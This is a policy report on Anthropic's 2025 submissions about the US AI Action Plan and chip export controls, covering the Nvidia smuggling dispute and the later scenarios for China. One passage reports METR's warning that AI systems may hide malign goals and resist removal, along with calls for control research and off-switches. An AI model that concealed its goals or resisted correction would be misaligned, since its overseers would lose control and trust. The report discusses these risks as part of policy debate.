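# Anthropic's submissions to the US government on the AI Action Plan and chip export controls

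## The March 2025 comment to the White House and the AI Action Plan

Anthropic, the American AI company that makes Claude, filed two public comments with the US government in 2025. The first, dated 6 March, gave the White House recommendations for a national AI strategy. The second, filed in April, addressed a Commerce Department rule on AI chip exports.

President Trump ordered the AI Action Plan in Executive Order 14179 of 23 January 2025. On 6 February, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public for ideas through a notice, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). Anyone could respond by 15 March, in up to 15 pages, on almost any AI topic, from energy to export controls.

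A comment like this is a letter of advice. OSTP promised to consider the comments and kept the right to reuse their wording in the Plan without attribution. NITRD, the federal office that collected them, has 10,068 on its web page *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*.

### Chips, compute and export controls

Export controls are legal rules that require a government licence to send goods, software or technology to certain foreign places or people. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The rules cover AI chips because the chips supply compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models. Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without repeating the training.

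BIS began to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022. Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips, designed versions for China that fell below the limits, and in October 2023 BIS changed its performance measures to cover them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market was the H20. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and put 140 more Chinese entities on its list of restricted parties. Chinese firms could still get American chips through third countries. On 15 January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or diffusion rule, to close that route. The United States and 18 partner countries needed no licence under the rule, while most other countries faced caps on the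 compute they could buy. BIS would by default refuse applications for a third group, which included China and Russia. The rule also covered the unpublished weights of the most advanced models.

### The six recommendations

Anthropic (2025) based its comment on a forecast that "powerful AI" could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027. This is the company's own term for systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields and work on their own for days or weeks. If the forecast was right, the government would have to deal with such systems during the presidential term that had just begun.

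Anthropic first asked the government to build up its ability to test foreign and domestic AI models for national security risks, such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The Commerce Department already had a small body for this, the AI Safety Institute, which had voluntary agreements with Anthropic and other companies to test their models. Anthropic asked the administration to preserve the institute and to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's standards agency, develop a full set of national security tests with the defence and intelligence agencies. It also asked for classified computing facilities for the testers.

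The comment went beyond voluntary testing in only one place. Anthropic wrote that if evidence showed that AI systems posed critical national security risks, the government should require developers to test for them, but that officials first needed the means to gather that evidence. Anthropic was therefore not asking for a binding rule in 2025. The AI policy newsletter Transformer, in *What AI companies want from Trump*, described Anthropic's proposed steps as "nothing particularly stringent". Jones (2025), in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, pointed out that government testing would also have changed little for the company, because it had already let US and British testers examine an earlier Claude model.

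On export controls, Anthropic asked the government to ban unlicensed sales of the H20 to China, tighten the terms of the diffusion rule, and give BIS more money for enforcement, since controls have little effect if nobody checks where the chips go. It also called for export restrictions on "certain model weights" but didn't specify a threshold or which models it meant.

The third set of requests, on security at AI laboratories, follows from the second. A foreign government that cannot buy the chips can still steal what other people's chips have produced. Anthropic argued that the theft of even one frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, could significantly harm the whole system of export controls. Its proposals included:

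- classified and unclassified channels through which laboratories and intelligence agencies would warn each other of threats;
- faster security clearances for people in the industry;
- a top priority for intelligence on foreign AI projects;
- NIST standards for the physical and digital security of AI computing clusters;
- technical standards for confidential computing, which keeps weights and user data encrypted even while a chip is processing them.

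The comment also set a target of 50 additional gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027. Anthropic projected that the computers needed to train a single frontier model would draw about five gigawatts by then. It expected several American companies to be training such models, which would require "tens of additional gigawatts" nationally, and running the finished models for customers would take substantial power on top of that. Anthropic did not publish the number of developers it had in mind or the split between training and use, so the target is a round figure that fits these estimates but does not strictly follow from them. For example, five companies with one five-gigawatt cluster each would need 25 gigawatts for training, leaving 25 for everything else.

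Running around the clock, 50 gigawatts would be about a tenth of US electricity consumption, which averages a little under 500 gigawatts. Jones badly understated this by calling it enough to run a large city. To reach 50 gigawatts, Anthropic proposed faster permits, quicker approval of transmission lines, and federal land for power plants and data centres. It warned that without the power, American developers might move their work to authoritarian countries with cheap energy, where their model weights would be easier to steal.

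The fifth recommendation was that the administration find every case where federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to that work. Anthropic suggested starting with large civilian programmes, such as tax processing and the backlogs at the Social Security Administration, and asked the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to speed up their AI purchases. The company had a direct interest in this recommendation because government agencies were already Claude customers.

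In its last recommendation, Anthropic wanted the Census Bureau to add questions about AI to its surveys of how Americans spend their time and how businesses operate, in enough detail to show which tasks AI was taking on. It also wanted the government to study how AI might change the tax base. Income and payroll taxes supply most federal revenue, so a large shift of work from people to machines would affect how much the government collects. In its conclusion, Anthropic went beyond the six numbered recommendations and asked the administration to encourage AI companies to disclose more about how they develop, test and secure their models, and to agree on a common standard for doing so.

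### The national security framing

OSTP had asked how to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance", and Anthropic used similar language in its comment. It supports American "dominance and leadership" in AI in the first sentence, and in the conclusion it looks forward to a country that "remains dominant over China and our other adversaries". The word "safety" appears only in proper names, nearly always the AI Safety Institute's, as Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* observed. Platformer's columnist, Casey Newton, whose partner works at Anthropic, compared the company to a dog owner who hides a pill in peanut butter. On this reading, Anthropic wanted the administration to take AI risk seriously, so it described the subject in terms the administration would accept. The month before Anthropic's comment, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that the AI future would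 not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

Anthropic's comment cited DeepSeek R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that anyone can download. Anthropic reported that in early tests R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the wording made a malicious purpose clear. It also conceded that R1 had no direct national security-relevant capabilities. The test therefore measured how rarely R1 refused, and a model that rarely refuses but has little relevant knowledge is not much use to a weapon maker. Anthropic did not give the number of questions or other models' results on the same test.

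The finding about dangerous ability concerned Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which showed "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support parts of biological weapons development. Both findings are reasons for a government to test models. The one about Claude is arguably the better reason, but Anthropic used the Chinese model to show why testing was of "crucial importance".

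The ten-page comment barely addresses the risk that an AI system might pursue aims its makers never intended and escape their control. Anthropic came closest in the last item on its list of laboratory security measures. It proposed that the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence study what requirements might become appropriate to ensure "sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models", meaning models that carry out long tasks on their own. Nearly all the surrounding items concern theft and foreign adversaries.

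One commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, criticized Anthropic's announcement under an automated repost of it. The commenter complained that everything in it was about misuse and beating China and that there was "nothing about accident/systematic risks". They wanted Anthropic to have said that AI could cause harm without anyone intending it, and that preventing this would require changing what companies build, not only testing it afterwards. They compared AI to a car that would need seatbelts and maybe a speed limit. They guessed that some work on keeping AI under control might in practice be done under the heading of "testing for national security capabilities", but thought that was not enough.

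The obvious reply is Newton's point about peanut butter. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AI Action Plan Responses* partly supports it, warning that the companies' comments were political documents, probably written with their audiences in mind. But neither source quotes Anthropic as giving this reason, and others who wrote to the same office were blunter. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told the White House in its *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025) that AI systems will plausibly end up with unintended or malign goals, conceal the fact and resist attempts to remove them. It asked for standards on measuring, among other things, how well a model can subvert its controls. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* called for mandatory off-switches. These groups had less to lose by annoying federal agencies because they had no product to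 sell them, but their letters make it hard to argue that the subject could not be mentioned.

### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI filed a week after Anthropic, and its submission differed mainly in the legal protections it sought. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership in which companies would share information with the federal government in return for protection from state AI laws. He suggested that a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute could serve as the companies' single point of contact. OpenAI also asked the government to defend training on copyrighted material as fair use, arguing that Chinese developers would use the same data regardless. Anthropic raised neither state laws nor copyright. On chips, OpenAI wanted to keep the diffusion rule's three tiers but move many more countries into the top one, while Anthropic wanted the rule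 tightened. Both companies asked for faster permits for power and data centres, more use of AI in government, and quicker clearances, and both cited DeepSeek as a warning.

### What the Action Plan took up

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. By then the Commerce Department had renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and BIS had announced that it was rescinding the diffusion rule, which made Anthropic's requests about that rule moot. The table compares Anthropic's other main requests with the Plan's text.

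| Anthropic's request, March 2025 | Action Plan, July 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the AI Safety Institute; test models for national security risks | CAISI to evaluate frontier models in partnership with developers | Adopted |
| Controls on the H20 and on certain model weights | Neither | Absent |
| More funding for enforcement at BIS | New enforcement effort with intelligence agencies; no funding | Partly adopted |
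| Threat sharing between AI laboratories and intelligence agencies | Information-sharing centre for critical infrastructure; general help for developers against security risks | Partly adopted |
| Security standards for AI computing clusters | Standards for high-security data centres, for military and intelligence use | Partly adopted |
| Priority for intelligence on foreign AI projects | The same | Adopted |
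| 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027 | No figure | Absent |
| Faster permits; federal land for data centres and power | Both | Adopted |
| AI across federal work | Language models for all staff whose work could benefit | Adopted |
| New survey questions on AI use | Labour-market studies from data that agencies already collect | Partly adopted |
| Faster clearances; a study of the tax base | Neither | Absent |
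| Common standard of disclosure by AI companies | Nothing | Absent |

On the day the Plan was released, Anthropic wrote that many of its recommendations "reflect" Anthropic's March comment. The two documents do overlap, but some of Anthropic's examples misdescribe the Plan. Anthropic credited the White House with tasking the Office of Management and Budget to address "resource constraints, procurement limitations, and programmatic obstacles" to federal AI adoption. Those words come from Anthropic's March comment, and the Plan has no such item. Anthropic also welcomed an update of procurement standards that would remove barriers to AI in government. The White House did promise to update its procurement guidelines, but the update would add a condition that agencies contract only with developers whose language models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias".

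A match in the table does not mean that Anthropic's letter caused the policy. Trump had declared a national energy emergency on his first day in office, six weeks before the comment, and Anthropic itself praised the administration's efforts on energy. OpenAI had suggested using "categorical exclusions" to exempt AI infrastructure from some environmental reviews, and the White House adopted such exclusions for data centres. Anthropic had asked only for streamlined permits. Support for a government testing body was also widespread. In a talk, *The White House AI Action Plan*, Mark Brakel said that a role for NIST in oversight was the one thing almost all commenters agreed on. This can only be a loose impression of thousands of letters, but it fits the comments of OpenAI and METR, which both wanted the government to develop standards for testing frontier models.

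The AI Action Plan says the inner workings of frontier AI systems "are poorly understood" and announces a research programme that Anthropic had not requested in its March comment. The programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, covers interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), AI control and resistance to attack. Anthropic commended it in July. The programme suggests that officials would have considered a request for control research if Anthropic had made it on national security grounds. It doesn't show that they would have welcomed a letter about AI with malign goals, because the White House's interest was in making AI dependable enough for defence.

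Anthropic's main domestic complaint in July was that the Plan did not do enough on disclosure. It wanted a single national standard requiring leading developers to report publicly on their safety tests and on how they manage catastrophic risks. This was firmer than its position in March, when it had proposed encouraging companies to share information. It also opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as "too blunt an instrument", and said states should stay free to act if the federal government did not. The Plan, by contrast, told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds. The sharpest disagreement was over exports, because the administration had just reversed itself and decided to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China.

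## The April 2025 comment on the diffusion rule and the dispute with Nvidia

Anthropic filed its second comment on 29 April 2025, about two weeks before companies had to comply with the diffusion rule. It wanted the Trump administration to keep and tighten the rule, while Nvidia, whose chips Anthropic uses, wanted significant changes. Within days the two companies were arguing in public about how smugglers get chips into China.

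### How the diffusion rule worked

BIS cannot watch every data centre in the world. The rule therefore limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, so that fewer would be left over to reach China. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the system in detail.

The caps applied to a large middle tier of countries, between the 18 partners and embargoed states such as China. It grouped India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland with Yemen. BIS set the caps in total processing power, which analysts convert into numbers of H100s, the Nvidia chip that was then the industry standard.

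| Purchases by the middle tier, in H100 equivalents | What the rule required |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,699 for one buyer | Notice to BIS, but no licence; not counted towards the national cap |
| Up to 49,901 for a whole country, through 2027 | A licence |
| Up to about 320,000 by the end of 2027 for an approved company | Strict security measures and approval from four federal departments |

A full national allocation would have cost roughly $1.25 billion. It had to last until the end of 2027, and newer chips would have used it up faster because each one does more work. CSIS calculated that 50,000 H100s equaled about 13,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. The middle tier would have fallen further behind as chips improved, and CSIS believed this was the intention.

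American companies could get a single approval to build data centres across the middle tier. To qualify, they had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and at least three-quarters in the United States and partner countries combined. They could put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country.

The licence requirement for unpublished model weights applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the level CSIS used to describe models such as GPT-4.

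### The objections

The most common objection was that countries that could not get enough American chips would buy Chinese ones. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told members of Congress that the rule would force American chipmakers to retreat from the rest of the world, as they had already had to from China. Huang said that Huawei, the Chinese company that makes the main rival chips, was "already stepping in" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*).

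Nvidia had sales at stake, but CSIS had a similar worry. CSIS didn't expect Huawei to fill the gap soon, because Huawei was one to two generations behind in chip performance and manufacturing. It was more concerned about how middle-tier governments would respond over several years. Some might move towards China, and others might work together to build a modest AI industry that depended on neither the US nor China. The exemption for published weights also let them build on freely available models, and Chinese developers released the most of these.

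Poland and the Baltic states, which strongly support American security policy, had reason to resent their place in the middle tier. Malaysia stood to lose the most. Its data centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, and the American cloud company Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion there, which would probably have exceeded the 7 percent limit. A few countries in the Middle East and Central Asia would have gained. Their buyers had needed a licence for any advanced chip, and the rule would have let them place small orders without one.

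### What Anthropic asked for

In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), Anthropic asked the administration to keep the rule in force while it considered changes, arguing that a pause would give Chinese firms time to stockpile. Its best figures were for the H20, which the administration had restricted earlier that month. Chinese firms had ordered 1.3 million H20s, worth $16 billion, before the restriction, on top of the million that Nvidia had shipped to China in 2024. These orders show that Chinese buyers hurry when they expect a control. But they were legal purchases direct from Nvidia, so they do not show that Chinese firms were stockpiling through third countries, the route the diffusion rule would have closed.

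Anthropic also wanted to let middle-tier countries obtain more chips by signing agreements with the US government. A country with a high risk of smuggling would have to sign one before it could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. It would have to align its export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and against remote use of its chips by China, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. The rule already allowed agreements between governments, and Anthropic proposed expanding that provision.

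Anthropic's request that bore most directly on smuggling was to lower the exemption for orders under 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million. In a summary published the next day, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), Anthropic warned that smugglers could place several orders just below the limit. Thirty buyers who each used the full exemption would together import more chips than the national cap allowed, all without a licence. Anthropic left the choice of a new limit to the committee of four federal departments that reviews buyers, because a lower limit would also delay ordinary customers.

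Finally, Anthropic repeated its March requests for more enforcement money at BIS and for export restrictions on "certain model weights", again without specifying which.

### Keeping data centres in the United States

Much of the comment concerned China's need for American chips, but Anthropic also defended the rule as a way to keep AI data centres in the United States. Companies build where power is cheap and governments offer subsidies, and several countries were offering both. Anthropic argued that chips and electrical grid equipment were too scarce for the industry to build at home and overseas at the same time. Without the rule's caps, the country might depend on foreign data centres for its own computing within three to five years. The caps would require foreign investors who wanted large-scale compute to pay for it in the United States.

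Anthropic compared data centres to computer chips, solar panels and batteries. The American share of world chip production fell from 40 percent in 1990 to 12 percent, and Chinese firms came to dominate the other two industries. The comparison is loose, because other countries became better or cheaper at making those products. An American company that runs a data centre in Malaysia with American chips still owns the equipment and knows how to build another, although the host government gains some power over it.

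According to CSIS, more than half of the world's AI data centre capacity was already in the United States, and more than three-quarters was in the United States and partner countries. Planned capacity in North America was about four times that of the Asia-Pacific region. These figures don't show an exodus either, and the industry as a whole could therefore have met the 50 and 75 percent limits without moving much capacity. The best evidence for Anthropic's side is Malaysia's projected 35-fold growth in four years, because it shows how fast the balance could change.

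Anthropic was also inconsistent about how soon the build-out would need more power. The April comment cites a projection of 50 additional gigawatts by 2030, but less than two months earlier Anthropic had told the White House that the industry would need that much by 2027.

### The smuggling evidence

To justify licensing across most of the world, Anthropic needed to show that smuggling was a serious problem. It described four cases but overstated the strength of each.

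Anthropic wrote that smugglers had got around export controls by "hiding processors in prosthetic baby bumps". There was one such case, in 2022. Chinese customs officers stopped a woman crossing from Macau with 202 Intel processors and nine iPhones under a fake belly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Smuggler Hid Over 200 Alder Lake CPUs in Fake Silicone Belly*. The processors were ordinary desktop chips, which the controls on AI chips did not cover. She was more likely trying to avoid Chinese import charges than American export law.

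The lobster case was also real. Hong Kong Customs (2023) announced that officers had searched a car leaving the territory, which the driver had declared empty, and found 280 kilograms of live lobsters and 70 graphics cards, together worth about HK$600,000 ($76,500). Tom's Hardware's *Smugglers Hid 70 Graphics Cards Among 617 Pounds of Live Lobster* reported that, from the official photograph, the cards appeared to be Quadro K2200s, an old entry-level Nvidia model with four gigabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, and nobody trains frontier models on K2200s.

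Anthropic cited a "major smuggling operation" in which 53,000 banned American chips, worth $12 million, went to China through a South Korean company. That is about $226 a chip. By Anthropic's own figure of $40 million for 1,700 H100s, an H100 cost about $23,500, roughly a hundred times as much. According to the Tom's Hardware article that Anthropic cited, *Chip smuggling operation that sent 53,000 banned American chips to China*, the smuggled chips converted analogue signals to digital ones, and governments restricted them because they might be useful in weapons of mass destruction. The shipments also began in August 2020, more than two years before the United States controlled AI chips.

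The Korean case has some bearing on Anthropic's argument. The Korea Times' *2 Koreans caught for suspected smuggling of US chips to China* (2024) reports that the smugglers bought the chips legally through a real business in a friendly country, then sent them on in 144 air mail shipments disguised as product samples. The diffusion rule was meant to stop AI chips from taking a similar route.

Anthropic made its most serious error with the fourth case. It wrote that Singaporean prosecutors had alleged a $390 million scheme to transfer servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. Prosecutors had charged three men with deceiving the server makers Dell and Super Micro about where servers would end up, and told the court that the transactions totaled $390 million. But the destination they alleged was Malaysia, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m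 of transactions* (2025). The DeepSeek connection came from the local broadcaster Channel News Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore charges 3 with fraud linked to movement of Nvidia chips* (2025). When reporters asked Singapore's home affairs minister about it, he declined to speculate.

The link may still be real. Singapore Law Watch (2025) reported that the minister also said the servers most likely contained items under American export controls, and the US government was investigating whether DeepSeek had used banned chips. But Anthropic presented a press report about the Chinese company that mattered most to its argument as an allegation by prosecutors.

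Anthropic had better evidence, but its comment gives it only a single clause, which mentions several smuggling operations that regularly made deals worth more than $100 million. A footnote cites reporting about Nvidia's AI chips by the technology news site The Information.

### Nvidia's reply

On 1 May, an Nvidia spokesperson responded that American firms should innovate instead of telling "tall tales" about smugglers who hide "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" under fake bellies or among lobsters. The spokesperson also told CNBC that America could not "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI", according to TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!* (2025). Anthropic stood by its comment and told Fortune that shell companies and smuggling were a "well-documented issue", as Nolan reported.

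Nvidia was wrong to call the stories tall tales, because customs officers had made both seizures and the cards in the car with the lobsters appear to have been Nvidia's own products. But it was right that neither story was evidence about the smuggling of AI servers, which are far too big to hide under a coat. PC Gamer's *Nvidia denies 'tall tales' that chips are being smuggled* similarly concluded at the time that Anthropic was citing real cases but had no evidence about current smuggling methods, and that Nvidia was dismissing the concern.

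Nvidia's statement also didn't address Anthropic's larger claim that companies in third countries were buying chips and passing them to China. That claim doesn't depend on the lobster example, but Anthropic had made it easy for Nvidia to avoid the subject by choosing such colourful examples.

### What later cases showed

American prosecutors provided better evidence. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a smuggling network and seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash. A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 chips and more powerful H200s. Prosecutors said others in the network had relabelled Nvidia chips with an invented brand and declared them as generic computer parts, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025).

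In a much larger case in March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other men with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. They said the group sold servers to a company in Southeast Asia, then had them repackaged and sent on. About $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, according to Converge Digest's summary of the indictment. By the prosecutors' account, then, the scheme was at or near its peak in the same weeks that Nvidia was mocking Anthropic's stories.

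One of the three, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), the indictment describes Sun as a "fixer" who helped set up dummy servers and lied to a Commerce Department officer who came to inspect the real ones, which were already in China. The group allegedly used a hair dryer to attach serial numbers to the dummies. The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third man has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

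In this case, lowering the exemption for small orders would have made no difference, because the purchases were far too large to qualify. The national caps might have mattered more, since $2.5 billion is about twice what a middle-tier country's whole allocation of chips would have cost. But a licence works only if officials can check what the buyer does with the goods, and this group allegedly fooled an inspector. Enforcement at BIS, which Anthropic mentioned last and most briefly, therefore looks like the most useful of its requests.

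Nvidia long continued to deny that its most advanced chips were reaching China illegally. Huang dropped that position on 3 December 2026, when the Senate Banking Committee questioned him. According to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026), Huang now believes that computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled, and he blamed a complicated supply chain in which Nvidia sells to computer makers who sell to others.

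Huang's account of one customer raises doubts about Nvidia's attitude in 2025. He testified that he learned in 2024 that the government was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, was diverting chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang therefore already knew of the investigation when Nvidia issued its "tall tales" statement, a month or two before it dropped Megaspeed.

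Nothing has been proved against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments. He also maintained that Nvidia had complied with all export controls and never knowingly diverted chips, as The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reported. None of this makes the examples Anthropic chose more credible, but Anthropic was right about the larger point, which Nvidia had dismissed.

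### The withdrawal of the rule

The administration decided to withdraw the diffusion rule long before most of this evidence was public. On 13 May 2025, two weeks after Anthropic's comment and two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it. It raised largely the same objections as the critics, saying that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

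BIS promised a replacement but issued only guidance that day. BIS warned companies that using Huawei's AI chips could violate American export controls, and that letting Chinese firms train models on American chips could have consequences. It also listed signs that a buyer might be planning to divert chips. Sellers would have to spot suspicious customers themselves, without the support of a worldwide licence requirement or national caps.

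For large purchases, the administration turned to deals with individual governments. Export licences for the United Arab Emirates required the country to invest as much in American AI infrastructure as in its own. This addressed Anthropic's worry about data centres moving overseas by making foreign buyers pay for American capacity instead of limiting what they could build at home.

In 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that it was considering applying this approach more generally, but denied that it was bringing back the diffusion rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* describes a draft under which orders of up to 1,000 GB300s would get a quick review. By CSIS's conversion, that is about 3,800 H100s, more than twice the exemption Anthropic had wanted to lower, although these buyers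 would still need approval. Larger buyers would have to disclose their business activities and might have to accept inspections. For clusters of 200,000 GB300s or more, the buyer would have to invest in American AI infrastructure and its government would have to give security assurances, somewhat like the agreements Anthropic had proposed. The draft would also cover the 18 partner countries that the diffusion rule had not restricted.

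## The argument about Chinese AI, from DeepSeek to the 2028 scenarios

Both of Anthropic's 2025 filings relied on an argument that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published in January of that year. DeepSeek had just released R1, a reasoning model, meaning one that writes out its working before it answers. DeepSeek's reported training costs were so low that Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent, and many commentators concluded that export controls had failed. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, replied that the controls now mattered more than before. His case has five premises:

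1. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
2. Building it will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars.
3. China's own chips will not be able to compete with American ones any time soon.
4. Well-enforced export controls can stop China from getting millions of American chips.
5. A temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI systems can help to build better AI systems.

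If China got the chips, both countries would have such AI, and Amodei feared that China would then pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If China did not get them, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a while. He was least sure how long this American lead would hold, which he called "unclear".

### The DeepSeek calculation

DeepSeek reported that V3, the model on which it built R1, took 2,788,000 hours of chip time to train. At an estimated $2 an hour, that comes to about $5.6 million. American companies were spending far more, and RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) said the figure challenged assumptions about what frontier AI requires.

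Amodei argued that the figure was roughly what anyone should have expected. He estimated that developers were cutting the cost of training a model of a given quality about fourfold a year. V3 was also weaker than the American models of a year earlier. He put the gap at about a factor of two on the scaling curve, which relates training compute to a model's ability, so American developers could have matched V3 with about half the compute they had used. Multiplying the two factors gives eight, so a model like V3 at an eighth of the cost would have been normal.

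Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's comparable model, had cost "a few $10M's". If that means $20 million to $40 million, V3 was about four to seven times cheaper, a slightly smaller drop in cost than the trend predicted.

The result depends heavily on the fourfold rate, which was Amodei's guess. His team's published estimate from 2020, which counted only better algorithms, was 1.68-fold a year. At that rate, the expected saving would have been about 3.4-fold, and DeepSeek would have beaten the trend.

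Amodei's argument about what companies do with their savings is stronger, because it doesn't depend on an exact rate. More capable models are so valuable that developers spend the savings on training better ones instead of buying fewer chips. Developers with the most chips therefore gain the most from a cheaper method. The $5.6 million figure also left out research and failed attempts. DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. Amodei guessed that this number of chips was within a factor of two or three of what the major American developers had.

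Gregory Allen of CSIS reached a similar view in testimony to the House science committee. He saw some merit in the claim that the controls had failed to restrain China's AI sector, but rejected the idea that DeepSeek had shown that large numbers of advanced chips were unnecessary.

Anthropic was less consistent about how severe DeepSeek's chip shortage was. Amodei wrote in January that DeepSeek was not substantially more constrained than American companies. In April Anthropic told the Commerce Department that compute was China's "major bottleneck", and quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, saying that Chinese developers might need up to four times as much computing power to get the same results. Both statements can be true if the shortage would worsen with each new generation of chips, as Amodei expected. But then DeepSeek's early models are weak evidence that the controls were working.

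### From the H20 to the H200

Amodei's essay also called for a ban on Nvidia's H20. The chip's raw speed is only about a seventh of the H100's, which makes it poorly suited to most training. But its memory bandwidth, or how fast it can read data from memory, is slightly higher than the H100's.

Memory bandwidth matters when a finished model writes text. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again. The arithmetic takes little time by comparison, so a chip with fast memory does well even if it calculates slowly. Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer, which requires many of these reads. Developers also train them by having them write attempts at many problems and rewarding the correct ones, so the H20 can help with part of the training too.

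The Trump administration required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, and Anthropic applauded the decision in its comment that month. The administration reversed the decision in July. Officials argued that selling China a weaker chip would keep its developers dependent on American technology.

The next decision concerned the H200, a much better chip that calculates as fast as the H100 and has faster memory than either the H100 or the H20. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers. BIS then stopped presuming that it would refuse licences and began reviewing applications case by case, effective 15 January 2026, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. Exporters had to certify that there was enough supply in the United States and send shipments to an independent American laboratory for testing.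 They also had to list remote users based in China and several other countries, according to the rule's text in the Federal Register.

Amodei compared the decision that month to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison exaggerates the effect of any single sale. A few nuclear weapons change a country's military position at once, whereas Amodei's own argument concerns millions of chips, so the danger depends on how many H200s China gets. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China by December 2026, although it had earned $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips.

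### The two scenarios for 2028

In its May 2026 paper *2028*, Anthropic expanded the argument by describing two possible futures and asking policymakers to act in 2026 to bring about the first.

| | If the US tightens controls | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| American lead in AI models | 12 to 24 months, and growing | A few months |
| Chinese access to American chips | Enforcement increasingly blocks smuggling and overseas data centres | Both routes stay open, and Washington loosens its controls |
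| World market | Most countries use American AI | Chinese firms win customers with cheaper, slightly weaker models |
| Cybersecurity | Democracies fix their weaknesses before China can exploit them | Chinese military hackers get further into critical infrastructure |

By the paper's figures, Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic also cites a study's estimate that if the United States tightened its restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

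Anthropic asked for better-funded enforcement against smuggling, an end to Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centres, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. It also wanted action against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accused Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those outputs. It suggested passing a law to make clear that this is illegal, and making it easier for American developers and the government to share information. Finally, it asked the government to keep promoting American AI abroad.

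Two scenarios are too few to test the policy. Anthropic left out a future in which the United States tightens its controls and Chinese models stay close to American ones anyway, which is what a sceptic would predict.

### New controls in 2026

The administration soon acted on overseas data centres. American law had restricted the sale of chips to Chinese companies but not their use of chips owned by others abroad. In May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licences to buy the chips, as Quartz (2026) reported, but the reminder did not cover renting them.

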